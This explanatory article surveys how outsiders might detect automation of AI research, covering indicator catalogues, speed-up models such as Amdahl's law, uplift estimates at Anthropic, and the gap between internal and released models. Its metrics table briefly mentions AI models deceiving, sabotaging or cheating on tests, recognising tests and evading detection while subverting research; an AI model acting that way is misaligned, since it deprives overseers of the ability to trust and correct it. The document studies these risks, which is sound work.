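# Signs that AI research is being automated: unreleased models, internal deployment and AI tools inside the labs

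## What it means for AI research to be automated, and why outsiders must infer it

AI research, usually called AI R&D (research and development) in the field, is the work of making artificial intelligence systems better or safer. It includes finding ideas, writing code, training models and analysing results. Automating it means handing parts of that work to AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained theoretical for decades, but frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models, now use those models to help build the next ones. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

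The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Toner and colleagues warn that well before that point, people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to respond to what it produces. It is hard for outsiders to tell how close the companies are to recursive self-improvement or these earlier dangers, because most of the relevant facts are private.

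### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages that go back to a small interview study, Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). A researcher first chooses an idea, for example that a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. She then designs an experiment, which includes deciding what to train and compare, writing the code and collecting the datasets. Next, she runs it, often on many machines at once, and watches for crashes. Finally, she analyses the results and decides whether the idea deserves a larger trial.

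AI helps with all four stages, but more with some than others. Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers, who write and debug code, build simulated environments and keep experiments running, from research scientists, who form hypotheses, set priorities and interpret surprises. They find AI most useful for engineering, especially coding. A machine learning researcher at the workshop behind their report said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

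There is less evidence about AI's role in research tasks other than coding. AI could help to monitor large training runs, but Chan and colleagues find little data on how well it does so. In analysis, AI systems already draw charts and look for patterns across runs, and language models grade other models' outputs at a scale human staff could not match. Chan and colleagues also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two existing ideas is a much smaller task than deciding what a laboratory should work on next.

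Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has divided AI research into six categories and over sixty tasks and rated each on a scale from AL0, meaning no AI, to AL5, meaning full autonomy. As of October 2026, people still directed the work at the one company that outsiders have examined closely. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about eleven weeks inspecting internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless described "signs of life".

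### Capability, use, uplift and acceleration

Reports tend to conflate four claims. Capability means that a model can do a research task in a test. Use means that staff give the model such tasks in their real work. Uplift is how many times faster or more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster a company's models improve now than in some earlier reference period. Each can be true without the next. A model that passes a test may be hard to fit into real projects, and heavy use does not guarantee uplift. Toner and colleagues cite one study in which AI tools in some cases slowed software developers down.

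Readers most often skip the last step, and an invented example shows how it can fail. Suppose a company has 40 researchers and a computer cluster that can run 20 experiments a week. Preparing an experiment takes one researcher two weeks, so the staff prepare 20 a week and the cluster is exactly full. The company then builds a model that does well on tests of experiment coding, every researcher adopts it, and preparation time falls to one week. The model's capability, its use and the twofold uplift are all real. The staff now prepare 40 experiments a week, but the cluster can still run only 20, and the other 20 join a queue. If the company is no better than before at picking which 20 to run, it learns no more each week than it did, and its next model improves no faster. Choosing better from the longer list would bring some gain, but not necessarily a doubling. The next section covers the general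 rule for how speeding up one task affects the whole.

Anthropic is a real example of this gap. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Over roughly the same period, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models grew at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures measure different things, but bottlenecks don't explain the whole difference between them. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, so a good part of the 12-fold figure may be exaggeration.

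A company's models may also improve faster without any help from AI, because the company bought more computing power, obtained better data or hired well. A claim that AI speeds up AI research therefore needs both a measured change of pace and an argument about its cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy as two similar conditions. Capabilities must improve, or the company must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The cause is harder to check than the pace, which benchmark scores can measure, because it requires knowing what else changed inside the company.

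### Why the evidence stays inside the companies

Much of the evidence is commercially valuable, because rivals would like to know how a company uses its models in its research, how much computing power it devotes to them and which methods work. Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and to interviews with its researchers, and then used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision by arguing that showing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, and so worsen the risks that worry METR. The argument has some force, but it also coincides with the company's commercial interest. McCandlish accepted that, as a result,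 others cannot easily check METR's work.

Secrecy is not the only obstacle. Toner and colleagues note that companies often have little reason to spend money collecting such information, and that when they do collect it, they may share the parts that support a story for investors. They also found that neither California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, nor the European Union (EU) code of practice for makers of general-purpose models does much to reveal indicators of research automation. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, but not to publish measurements. The EU's AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. A stricter mandate could backfire, since some workshop participants with government experience valued what companies already tell agencies informally and feared that legal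 duties would put lawyers in charge of these exchanges.

Several groups study the available evidence. METR has the deepest access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, for its first Frontier Risk Report, it worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with private information on how the companies use them. Epoch AI works largely from public data. Policy researchers have concentrated on what to measure, and two groups have drawn up catalogues that most later discussion can build on.

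### Two catalogues of indicators

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published a set of 14 metrics in four groups in March 2026. For each metric, the table gives one of the weaknesses they discuss and their rating of how sensitive the metric is, meaning how reluctant a company is likely to be to share it.

| Group | Metric | What it records | One weakness | Sensitivity |
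|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Real research is messier | Low |
| | 2. Human–AI comparisons | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Depends on participants' skill | Low to moderate |
| | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged AI sabotage that checks catch | Sandboxes lack realism | Low to moderate |
| | 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency of models to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Models may recognise a test | Low to moderate |
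| | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in computation needed for a fixed score | Does not identify the cause | Low to moderate |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Self-reported use and speed-up | Subjective | Low |
| | 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in, say, launching training runs | Staff may understate it | High |
| Operational | 8. Time allocation | Researchers' hours by activity | Company priorities also shift hours | Low to moderate |
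| | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Companies define defects differently | Moderate to high |
| | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | AI may evade detection | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | 11. Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | Funding and labour markets also matter | Moderate to high |
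| | 12. Compute distribution | Computing power by purpose | Market demand also shifts it | High |
| | 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Larger training runs also raise it | Moderate |
| | 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from policy | Moderate to high |

Ten of the fourteen bear on how far automation has gone. The other four (3, 4, 9 and 10) concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the research. The sensitivity column matters to anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure. Benchmark scores, which are evidence of capability, and staff surveys, which are evidence of claimed uplift, are the easiest to share. Compute distribution would show directly how much of its computing power a company gives to its own AI agents, but it is among the hardest to share, so the public sees a skewed sample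 of the evidence.

*When AI Builds AI* is the other catalogue. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in January 2026, after a closed workshop in July 2025 that brought together people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. It groups indicators into three kinds:

- Broad capabilities that research would require: completing tasks that take people a long time, handling "messy" tasks with vague goals, and learning new facts and skills on the fly.
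- Benchmarks specific to AI research, arranged as a ladder from engineering, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership.
- Signs from inside the companies: the division of research spending, hiring patterns, the size of tasks that staff delegate to AI, the kinds of task that remain for people, the gap between internal and released models, measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions.

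Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially valuable and feasible to collect: performance on long tasks, measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions. Full automation requires AI to reach the top rungs of the ladder, but in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two. Data on the tasks that matter most might therefore appear only shortly before research is fully automated. As a partial remedy, they suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

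The two lists overlap heavily, and both measure AI's share of the work as well as the pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends tracking the share of code and experiments completed by AI agents alongside "effective compute", which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as if they were extra hardware. Neither kind of measure can replace the other, as the example of the invented company and its queue shows.

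Better data may not settle the argument about where automation leads. Participants at the CSET workshop held four rough views. In the "explosion" view, each gain in AI's contribution speeds up the next, and the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and far beyond. In the "fizzle" view, automation also rises, but a given effort yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off. A third view, named after Amdahl's law in computer science, is that the tasks AI cannot do limit the pace of everything else. In the "expanding pie" view, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may move very fast while people remain central to it.

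Participants expecting fast progress and those expecting slow progress could each reconcile contrary evidence with their view. If models are poor at operating a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slow progress see a limit to the models' intelligence, while the others see clumsy software that someone will soon fix. If models automate more tasks, those expecting fast progress see momentum, while the others reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. That seems right about the final outcome, but observations can at least exclude some answers to the narrower question of how much AI contributes now.

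### Questions to ask of every sign

Some signs of automation appear before it happens and others only afterward. Benchmarks can be leading indicators, because a model must be able to do a task before staff can rely on it for that task, but they give a poor idea of how long the delay will be. Spending, headcount and usage inside the companies are mostly lagging indicators. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time lagging indicators look alarming, the opportunity to act may have narrowed considerably. They add that if AI does nearly everything except one task that holds up the rest, automating that last task might barely move the metrics even as research progress speeds up sharply.

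A sign of automation may also have other causes. A company may have fewer researchers because AI has replaced some of them or because funding has run out. A company on the way to full automation might even hire more people, because the tasks left to them become more valuable. Combining metrics helps. Growth alone could explain a rise in the computing power a company devotes to its own use of its models, but it less easily explains a rise relative to the computing power devoted to serving customers.

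It also matters who took the measurement. A company sees everything but has a stake in the answer. An outsider with public data has no such stake but must rely on indirect evidence. METR is in between, because it takes donations and is not paid by the companies but depends on them for access and free use of their models. In METR's work at Anthropic, the company could decide which evidence to make public.

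A company may have reason to overstate or understate automation in the figures it reports. Toner and colleagues point to the temptation to impress investors, whereas Chan and colleagues suppose that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company can shape its figures without falsifying them, through its choice of questions. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, among other faults. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR said the public version of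 the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

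## How much faster research gets when part of it is automated

A rule from computer engineering gives the simplest answer. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, worked out how much faster a program runs when several processors share only part of it, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. Let p be the share of working time that a task took before AI, and s the number of times faster AI makes that task. The work as a whole then becomes faster by

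S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes a fraction p of research time s times faster, research as a whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose half of research time is coding, so p = 0.5, and AI makes coding 10 times faster. A week's work now takes 0.5 of a week for everything else and 0.05 for the coding, or 0.55 in all, so research goes about 1.8 times faster. If coding becomes 100 times faster, research goes 1.98 times faster. Even instant coding could only double the speed of research, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. In general, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If coding had taken 90% of the time, making it 10 times faster would make research 5.3 times faster, with a maximum of 10.

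Amdahl's law assumes that a researcher keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. But once code takes little time to write, she may write an extra test, or try three versions of an idea instead of one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law of 1988 for this case, in which the extra capacity goes into doing more routine work in the same time. The value of the additional code depends on how far it can make up for a shortage of everything else research needs. How far one input can make up for a shortage of another matters even more for the two main things an AI company spends its research money on.

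### Labour and computing power

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common one for research labour L and computing power K is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ is the weight on computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 the two work only in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Below 1 the scarcer input eventually sets a ceiling, and above 1 it does not. The table holds computing power fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and raises labour, as a large staff of AI researchers would.

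| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to ρ = −0.2, the value used for a chart in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. On that chart, the pace of progress levels off at about 30 times today's, however many automated researchers are added. A modest increase in the elasticity, from 0.5 to 0.83, therefore turns a doubling into a speedup that most people would call an explosion.

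Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A firm that can easily substitute one for the other should move heavily towards computing power when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. The four firms did, and the estimate was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Because the largest models keep growing, the price of such an experiment has risen faster than salaries, and the estimate fell to roughly zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help either while the largest models keep growing, since they reduce the computing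 power needed for the experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion.

The choice between the two estimates depends on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, which Whitfill and Wu could not test. They also had only 27 company-years of data and staff counts that don't separate researchers from salespeople, and they assumed a single ratio of research to training compute for every firm and year.

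### Diminishing returns, and when the loop feeds itself

Extra research effort also buys less and less progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation for this:

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ the speed at which it improves, R the research output and δ a constant. The exponent λ is the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, which accounts for people or agents duplicating one another's work when they work in parallel. If λ were 0.6, doubling research output would make technology improve only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. For example, laboratories have already removed duplicated text from their web data and corrected the balance between model size and training data, so they can't make those gains again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty,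 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot clears the low branches quickly, and an early burst of discoveries may likewise be a poor guide to the harder ones that remain.

Better models also speed up further research, which works against these losses. In the limiting case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, summarises the balance between the two effects in one number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

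Without duplication, an r of 0.5 means that the next doubling of efficiency needs four times as much research as the last one. The workforce has only doubled, so the next doubling takes twice as long, and progress slows. With r = 1, the next doubling needs twice the research from twice the workforce, so it takes the same time. With r = 2, it needs only 1.4 times the research and takes about 30% less time, and every later doubling is shorter again. Progress keeps accelerating as long as r stays above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r held at that level and nothing else limited progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They add that progress could be limited by too little computing power for experiments, too little data, tasks that are hard to automate,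 and training runs that can last three months or more.

No company has reached full automation, so a model of partial automation would be more useful. Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output from each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit total output, as in Amdahl's law. With a share α of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, output can reach at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone. At σ = 0 that is exactly Amdahl's 1/(1 − α). At the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks allows up to about six times the output, rather than Amdahl's two, because plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread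 more thinly across more tasks.

Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if the returns on both capability and efficiency exceed 1. Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimated capability returns were 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the efficiency returns, which play the role of r above, were only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. That figure is probably too high, because the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as computing power. It leaves out the scarcity of chips for experiments, which produced Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero.

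### What eight times as much code implies

The same theory can be used to estimate uplift from a change in output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what serial uplift that implies for research, meaning how many times faster every researcher would have to work, at everything, to match the benefit of AI. Having the same researchers work ten times faster is different from having ten times as many researchers, because the larger group would duplicate one another's work.

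Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and that researchers divide their hours to get the most research done. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, uplift is the rise in code output (8x) raised to the power of coding's old share of time (0.5), which gives 2.83x.

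Uplift depends little on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would cut coding to about 17% of their time, and could have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding about 23 times faster. The hours this frees would bring uplift to 2.75. If code substitutes easily, with an elasticity of 3, researchers would spend 95% of their time coding, a 4.2-fold speed-up would explain the extra code, and uplift would be 3.07. The two figures are similar partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity cancels out when code output has grown by e² (about 7.4 times), which happens to be close to 8.

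Amdahl's law doesn't fit the eightfold rise in code. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, and coding had taken half the time, researchers who divided their time well would at most have doubled their code. Kwa takes the rise as evidence that code can substitute for other work more easily than that, and rules out elasticities of substitution below about 0.5. One reader of his post used the same mathematics to suggest that substitution may be hard and that the researchers may be dividing their time badly.

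This is the weak point of the argument, and most of the objections are about it. AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the middle of that range, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4, and uplift falls to about 2 in a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up important code less than trivial code. Much of the new code may also have little value. An author on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because people would use it to produce "lots of very low value code". Kwa's colleague Nate Rush combined the two problems. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is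 nearer 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

Other readers pointed out that much of Anthropic's code goes into products such as its coding tools, which may earn a lot without advancing research, and that staff have a reason to inflate a figure their employer publishes. A developer who works with coding agents said that product ideas now limited his work, and that he found good ones about as often as before.

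Kwa argues that wordier code cannot explain most of the recent rise in code per person, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and by most accounts the newer models are not much wordier. He says less about low-value code, which could have grown during those months. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but warns that the mathematics had been checked by Claude and not by a second person. His argument shows that eight times the code cannot mean eight times the research under any of these assumptions. The lower end of the range is much less certain, because it depends on the value of code that nobody outside Anthropic has read.

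Even a sound estimate of uplift covers only labour. To estimate the effect on research as a whole, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, in which an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster. He therefore sees no contradiction with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress, since a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. But the formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and computing power. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, an uplift of 2.83 would make research only 1.55 times faster, and a doubling would take an elevenfold uplift. Using staff productivity to judge how near Anthropic is to its own threshold therefore depends on an elasticity that Whitfill and Wu found to be highly uncertain.

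### Why the loops looked too weak in September 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to check the feedback loop against data. Despite the title, the paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. As METR noted when two of its researchers introduced the paper, some people apply the term to any feedback from models to their own improvement, and others only to fully autonomous growth. The economists instead study self-sustaining acceleration, in which capabilities improve ever faster without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

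They draw the research process as a diagram of arrows. Each arrow carries an elasticity in the ordinary sense, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link is enough to weaken the whole. The loop that matters most runs from better algorithms to more capable models and back to the discovery of better algorithms, and the condition for it to sustain itself is

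return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The third term is about 6.5, meaning that multiplying effective computing power by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The second term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

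Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong a claim it is. On a straightforward reading, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour without AI. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required roughly a tenfold uplift. Anthropic's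 informal polls gave an average of 12-fold, but they are weak evidence and concern a newer model.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates behind it. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, so at 9% the loop would already sustain itself. But making staff four times as productive does not quadruple research effort, because research also depends on computing power. With Greenblatt's weights, the fourfold uplift becomes a little over twofold, or about 5% a point, which is below even the lower threshold. The evidence slightly favors the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude the same, but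 judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and includes the same caveat.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee staying above it. AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. If training needs two processes and AI reduces the resources used by only one, overall efficiency stops improving much once that process uses very little. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a low-level routine that already runs at 50% of the hardware's potential can at most double in speed. Progress would then speed up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. An acceleration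 might also stay confined to skills that are easy to verify, such as optimising code, so benchmark scores would rise much faster in those areas than in others. Slower feedback loops, which the calibration leaves out, could help sustain the acceleration, because better models bring in revenue that buys more chips and data.

### What outsiders cannot measure

Every model in this section needs a few numbers that the companies have or could collect. The table sets out the main ones.

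| Quantity | What it decides | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on each research task, before and after AI | Amdahl's ceiling; how well code replaces other work | Assumptions, such as half the time on coding | Time records from the companies |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Estimates from 3 to 10 times a year | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
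| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | Growth in research effort | Partial estimates for staff and experiments, none for agents | Yearly spending on each, with prices |
| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Whether chips set a ceiling | 2.58 or about zero | Trials or manager surveys inside companies |
| Gain in research effort from one more ECI point | Strength of the main loop | About 9%, from staff reports | Trials that compare successive models on real research |

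How fast efficiency grows matters most to whether the loop will eventually sustain itself. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Spending on AI agents matters more for how strong the loop is now, but there is almost no public data on it. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, without saying what the share was. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended anywhere from a trivial amount to most of the total.

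More is known about how much compute goes to experiments, but the figures conflict. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would, and it would affect their estimate based on near-frontier experiments most.

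The elasticity is the hardest to estimate from outside, because that requires knowing what would have happened with a different mix of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would suggest a low elasticity and a limit on what automated researchers can add.

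## The gap between released and unreleased models

Outsiders can test only the models that companies release, while the companies' own researchers work with newer ones. If those newer models speed up research, the companies benefit for months before the public sees them, and estimates of the speedup based on public models come out too low. Toner and colleagues therefore list the gap among their signs from inside the companies. A wide gap is weaker evidence that research has already accelerated, though some readers treat it that way, because a company can also widen the gap by delaying releases.

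### Lag, points and months

People measure the gap in three ways. Release lag is the time from the end of a model's training, or from its first internal use, to its public release. The public-private gap is the difference in capability on a given date between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use, measured for example in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Dividing that difference by a rate of progress gives the gap in months of progress.

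A simple model links the units. Suppose a company releases every one of its best models unchanged, always after the same lag L. The best public model today is then whatever was the company's best internal model a time L ago. If I(t) is the score of the best internal model at date t, the gap in points is

G = I(t) − I(t − L) = r × L,

where r is the average rate at which the internal score rose over the lag. The gap in points is the release lag times the internal rate of progress.

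If a hypothetical company's best internal model gains 15 points a year and reaches the public after half a year, the gap between its released and unreleased models is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points. If its research becomes twice as fast and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. The gap also reaches 15 points if research continues at the old pace and the lag grows to a year, or if the lag grows to eight months and the pace to 22.5 points a year. A widening gap can therefore mean faster research, a longer lag or both, and nobody can tell which without measuring the pace or the lag separately.

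The figure in months of progress also depends on the rate used to calculate it. A gap of 15 points is a year of progress at the company's old pace and half a year at its new one. Dividing the gap by the current internal rate just gives the release lag, so a figure in months adds information only when it uses an older rate.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives enough data to estimate the gap between its released and unreleased models. The scores of the company's leading models on AECI, its own version of the index, had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, scored about 1 point above that trend line, and Claude Mythos Preview, which was not, scored about 5.8 points above it. Because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview slightly earlier, when the trend line was lower, the gap between their scores was a little under 4.8 points, or about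 four months of progress at the old rate. This is a minimum, because Anthropic may already have had a better model.

The blog post *Over eight months of progress in two* also measures the jump to Mythos Preview in months of progress. Eight months of progress in two calendar months would put a model six months ahead of schedule, close to the five months that 5.8 points represent on Anthropic's own trend.

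Changes in the lag also distort the public record. Suppose the invented company's research runs at a steady 15 points a year while its lag grows from three months to nine over one year. In that year, public models gain only six months' worth of progress, or 7.5 points, while internal models gain 15, and the gap triples from 3.75 to 11.25 points. Someone who watched only the public models would conclude that progress had halved. If research speeds up while the lag stays constant, public models still improve at the old pace until the first models from the faster period come out.

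Companies release a few models a year, so the gap moves in steps. It falls to nearly nothing on the day a company releases its best model and jumps when the next one finishes training. A single measurement therefore depends heavily on its timing in this cycle. Some internal models are never released and so have no release lag, but the company still has a lag, which is the time since its own best model was only as good as the best public model is now.

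### How outsiders date a model they cannot use

The simplest evidence is in the documents published with a release. A system card sometimes gives the date when training ended, and more often contains test results or staff opinions that the company must have collected before the release. The system card for Mythos Preview included the fourfold uplift that staff reported, so they had been working with the model for some time before the announcement. Such evidence shows only the minimum lag, and the actual lag may be longer.

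Outside evaluations also give a minimum for the gap. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the group evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before the model's release that month. But evaluators do not always see the newest model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR also reviewed the risk report as it stood on 27 April, almost three weeks after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so that review described a model that was no longer the company's best.

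Companies also announce results from models that the public cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic credited an unreleased version of Claude with improving a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An announcement like this proves that a model existed by a certain date, but it includes no score on a general index, so it is little help in measuring the gap in points.

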